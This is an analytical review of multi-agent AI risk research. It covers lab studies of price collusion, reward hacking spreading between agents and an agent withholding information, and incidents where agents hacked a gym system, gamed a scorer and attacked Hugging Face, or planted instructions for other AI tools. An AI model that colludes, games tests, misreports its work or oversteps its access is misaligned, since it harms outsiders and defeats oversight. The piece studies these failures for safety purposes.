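In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents served their principals well, but in a way that would have harmed outsiders. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

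When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happened or how much it would have cost buyers.

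*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI agents acting as sellers could drift into keeping prices high without a channel for coordinating. Warning the agents not to collude was often not enough. Making each agent more obedient to the seller it works for would not solve this problem, since that seller gains from the high price.

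Anthropic's *hidden-profile* task tested agents that shared a goal. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the first, but each agent also knows something the others don't, and together these private facts show that the second is better. The group will choose correctly only if its members share their private facts and take each other's information seriously.

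In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty came from splitting the information between agents.

Trusting other agents more would not be a general solution. Anthropic also tested agents that chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

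Larger teams had other difficulties. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, the older models failed to combine much of their work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work. All the games were bad. On a simpler task, finding security flaws, 45 cooperating agents found about as many flaws per unit of computing as agents working separately, once Anthropic limited the comparison to the same parts of the code. The two methods found mostly different flaws, so using both was worthwhile.

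### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where the record didn't show whether cheats had been accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

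Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate was more effective if it came in time. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, but 82% copied one that had been marked.

This study involves many agents, but they all worked under the same rules, and none had a principal whose interests clashed with another's. The failure was that agents disobeyed their shared instructions. Vaid shows that an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents, so developers cannot establish even single-principal alignment by testing agents one at a time. But better training of individual agents may be enough to fix the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all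 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Does greater capability help?

Hammond and colleagues predicted that greater capability would tend to reduce miscoordination but might make conflict and collusion worse. The hidden-profile and lying-scout results support the prediction about miscoordination, since the strongest model did best in both.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut found an exception in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). They gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Each agent needed pieces that others held, and the others lost nothing by sending them. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Across the eight models tested, general capability did not predict performance.

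To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of perfect play when the system answered every request, but 15% when the system made the requests and o3 had only to answer them. So o3 could do the work but withheld information, and in its private reasoning it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Capability makes it easier for agents to coordinate, but these agents, like Vaid's cheats, were not following their instructions.

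The evidence on conflict is mixed. In the codebase experiment, the strongest model nearly always made peace and the oldest ones often didn't. This goes against the prediction, although the Mythos models were also good at winning by force. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. Successive models differ in training as well as capability, so neither comparison isolates the effect of capability.

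Changing how much the same model reasons is a cleaner test. Rehm did this in a version of the lake that could not feed everyone. With extended reasoning, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, but every successful group did so by expelling members. Emanuel Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a September 2026 CAIF post, cites two earlier studies in which reasoning models cooperated less. In Tewolde's own experiments, recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

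The prediction about conflict is therefore still open, and there is no general trend towards peace or hostility. The prediction about collusion is almost untested here, because Anthropic reports no comparison between stronger and weaker sellers.

### Remedies

Tewolde is mainly interested in changing the situation so that even selfish agents do better by cooperating. He and his colleagues had six models play each other in the same games under different arrangements. They scaled the results so that 0 is the outcome when everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

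| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| New partners, with a record of each one's recent behaviour | 0.321 |
| The same, with the history of the partner's past partners as well | 0.227 |
| A mediator that can act for agents that delegate to it | 0.695 |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each agent does | 0.801 |

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support full cooperation in these games. In practice, the models did best when the new incentives were explicit. Reputation requires an agent to interpret a partner's history, and giving agents extra history made the results worse. Tewolde cautions that other versions of these arrangements might rank differently. He also leaves open whether the arrangements would help agents collude against outsiders.

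The contracts worked in a setting where agents could rely on the payments being made, so the result supports the bargaining argument only for enforceable deals. Contracts also have an advantage over instructing agents to be considerate, because they can work even if some principals don't give that instruction.

Where agents share a goal, simpler measures can help. When Yadav and colleagues told agents exactly when to request, send and submit, GPT-5-mini's output doubled. A small bonus for sharing information nearly tripled o3's output. In GovSim, asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the shared resource last longer.

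Rehm let agents write their own laws and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were too scarce to feed everyone, laws made almost no difference. Agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised its success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

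### Copies, prompts and imaginary principals

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, but in practice agents will meet others from different companies and with different histories. Copies tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. More varied agents might avoid these problems but find it harder to understand each other. Affonso and Tewolde tested different models against each other, but in simple games with invented points.

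Small changes of wording can also matter more than the situation itself. In Rehm's experiments, a single sentence of framing could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. In one of Vaid's experiments, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and in 4 of 68 when not told this. A failure rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

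The principals are the hardest part to imitate. In the codebase experiment, the three users who wanted the software in different languages each existed only as a line in their agent's instructions. Real users could have explained why their choice mattered, agreed on one language, or told their agents to keep fighting.

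## Evidence from markets, live deployments and incidents

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In about 2017, many petrol station owners in Germany began letting software set their prices. The software learns from past sales, costs and prices, including competitors' prices, and tries to maximise its own station's profit. Its suppliers say that most customers let it run without human intervention. It can follow competitors' prices closely because, since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public authority, which passes the data on to price-comparison apps.

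In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) tested whether the software weakened competition. Stations do not announce that they use it, so the economists inferred this from their prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary. For each station, the team found the week when each of four measures changed most sharply: how often the price changed each day, how fast it followed competitors' prices, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. If the sharpest changes in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

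Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. To address this, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters was promoting it. Adoption prompted by headquarters is less likely to be the result of a station's own manager or local market. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. The method assumes that headquarters made no other changes at the same time that affected margins.

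Assad and her co-authors found that margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The software might have raised margins without collusion by predicting demand better, but better prediction should also help stations with no competitors nearby.

The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Hammond and colleagues cite a 28% rise where two stations both adopted, a figure from a 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors. In a later version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) put the rise at 38% and found that drivers paid about 4 euro cents more per litre. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for places with two or three stations, and Ershov gave 30% in a 2024 talk for MSI, a marketing research institute.

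The timing and the pricing behaviour also point towards collusion. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, and pricing programs in simulations also took a long time to learn to keep prices high. After both stations adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little to gain from undercutting if it expects its rival to cut prices immediately too.

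Hammond and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly suggest" the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. That inference is reasonable, but the economists saw only prices, not the programs that set them. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand. Some economic models predict that competing algorithms will raise prices even without collusion.

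Alternatively, competing stations may have used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If so, one company's design may have set prices at competing stations, which would make the German case weaker evidence about independent agents. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) documents a similar pattern among batteries that sell electricity, whose bids move together more closely when the same provider constructs them. That is not necessarily collusion either, because after a reform gave bidders better information about the market, bids rose when electricity was scarce and fell when it was abundant, as one would expect from well-informed competitors.

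*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) says there is substantial evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices, while *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* says there is little direct evidence on whether algorithms facilitate collusion. Both can be right, since prices can rise without collusion.

If the petrol stations' software did collude, then like the AI sellers in the laboratory experiments, it served its principals well at the expense of outsiders, in this case drivers. That would support the claim that aligning agents with their principals may not protect outsiders, but not the claim that the principals themselves will lose out, as the two farmers did.

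### The Flash Crash

Automated traders with different owners can also harm those owners. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. According to American regulators, one investment firm's program was selling a very large number of futures contracts, and it sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange's systems paused trading for five seconds.

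The crash shows that simple programs can form a feedback loop that none of their owners wants, and that a market-wide pause can break the loop without anyone changing the programs. It provides little evidence about agents that can negotiate or reason about each other, because these programs did neither. The selling program also had poor instructions, since its owner presumably cared about the price.

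### Live agents and other people's requests

An AI agent with an email account will get requests from people it does not work for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied how six agents handled such requests in February 2026. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messages and long-term memory. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave.

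In one case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not the password itself. Natalie then asked Ash to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash then disabled its email client and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

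Other agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to each other. Some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Some attempts to mislead the agents failed.

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, for which one example is enough, and they encouraged participants to look for them. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for use by several people, and they gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines. Most of what the agents did began with a request or instruction from a person, and they rarely acted on their own initiative.

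Unlike most of the laboratory experiments, this study involved real people with different wishes. But Ash failed by obeying the wrong person. A more loyal agent would have refused Natalie's request or asked Chris first, so the case mainly supports better single-principal alignment and better ways of checking who has authority over an agent.

An agent can also harm other people while pursuing its user's request. The Center for AI Safety reported in August 2026 that an OpenClaw agent, asked to book its user a place in a gym class, had hacked into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the class's waiting list. The incident involved the interests of other people on the list, but only one agent caused it.

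### Three incidents involving groups of agents

In August 2026, CAIF research strategist William Anderson argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that three more serious incidents were all "importantly multi-agent".

The first was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 targets, including major technology companies, with little human involvement. The hackers divided the work among several Claude agents. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation.

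In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

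Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to trick the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, sometimes under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. The agents also developed rules for managing shared tools, including ways to veto an action or call a halt, but they still came into conflict at times.

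The investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The data covered only a few weeks and left out a small part of the activity. OpenAI researchers said in a talk in August that agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had caused an outage inside the company on 4 July.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the third incident on 28 July 2026, during its own tests of hacking skill. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

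One of the agents also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. This was real coordination between agents that AISI was testing separately, but much less than at OpenAI. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

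### What the incidents say about groups and principals

Anderson's main conclusion is that safety is "often non-compositional". A group of agents may lack a safety property that each member has, as in the theorem about agents that each accept correction alone but not together. A group may also have dangerous abilities that no member has, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence of this. METR judged that the group in that attack achieved things that even long-running individual agents of similar ability probably could not have. But the investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

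It is less clear whether the group made its members behave worse. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have brought badly behaved agents together as well as influencing them. That might also explain why there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers", but this figure does not separate the board's influence from the selection of agents that found it. Vaid's experiments on cheating are better evidence of influence because they compared agents that could see a teammate's cheat with agents that could not.

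Anderson also notes that OpenAI had disabled monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. When he wrote, it was not clear how much alignment training the models had received, and he called his claims about the incident "somewhat speculative". He expects rogue groups to develop more ambitious goals than their members, but concedes that the evidence here is mixed, since the agents stayed focused on beating a test.

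None of the three incidents involved loyal agents whose principals had conflicting interests. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they shared an objective that OpenAI did not want them to pursue. AISI ran all the agents in its tests. Better single-agent alignment could have prevented both incidents, because neither would have happened if each agent had stopped when it recognised that an action was out of bounds. The spying campaign was misuse. The agents were doing what the hackers wanted, and Anthropic's problem was to stop its model from serving a harmful principal.

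The incidents are therefore stronger evidence that developers should worry about groups of agents than about multiple principals. A developer that tests agents one at a time may miss what a thousand of them can do together, even if they all work for the developer. OpenAI also believes that training its models to work as subordinates in a team made them more willing to defer to other agents, which a single company can change.

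In one part of the AISI incident, the agent tried to plant instructions that other people's AI coding tools might read and carry out. Such attacks would matter much more if most people had agents working for them, and a tool that is loyal to its user but easy to deceive would offer little protection. But the source of the problem would still be an ordinary alignment failure by the attacking agent.

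### Recording who each agent works for

The economists who studied Germany's petrol stations had to infer which ones used pricing software, and much of what the public knows about the three incidents comes from organisations that chose to disclose them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, sets out five areas where action could improve this evidence, drawing on a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

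The first is to *identify* agents, through standard IDs and registries of models. Even a simple list of which petrol stations use which program would help. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities compile one to find out whether margins rise when competitors use the same program, different programs or both.

The second is to *evaluate* how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to manipulation. According to Anderson, the safety documents that developers publish with new models contain very few such tests. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could similarly run pricing software in simulated markets and flag any program that punishes price cuts to keep prices high.

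The memo also proposes to *monitor* agents continuously, with automatic containment that can act as fast as they do, and to *report* incidents before they grow into wider failures. The trading pause in the Flash Crash was a simple form of containment. Regular reporting would be especially useful for estimating how common failures are, if it also covered how many agents were running without incident.

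Finally, the memo proposes to *incentivise* good behaviour through liability, insurance and standards that buyers set. The petrol stations show why existing law may not be enough. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a company that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if prices rise, because authorities look for explicit communication between competitors.

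These measures will be easier to apply in some settings than in others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents and can change or stop any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, as they might in an online marketplace. No organisation can control the whole system, and the organisations' differing incentives create new kinds of failure. In *open environments*, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents, and an agent may not know whom it is dealing with.

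OpenAI's and AISI's agents were under singular governance, at least until they reached outside systems. Cooperative AI researchers are mainly concerned with the other two settings, where there is much less evidence from agents built on language models, partly because few such systems exist. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents by design, and that agents dealing with the public usually had narrow tasks and strict limits.

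A company's AI system may nevertheless already be interacting with agents the company doesn't govern, without the company noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to serve human customers can end up dealing with the customers' own AI agents. If a company recorded when this happened and how the exchanges ended, it would have data on agents that work for different principals.
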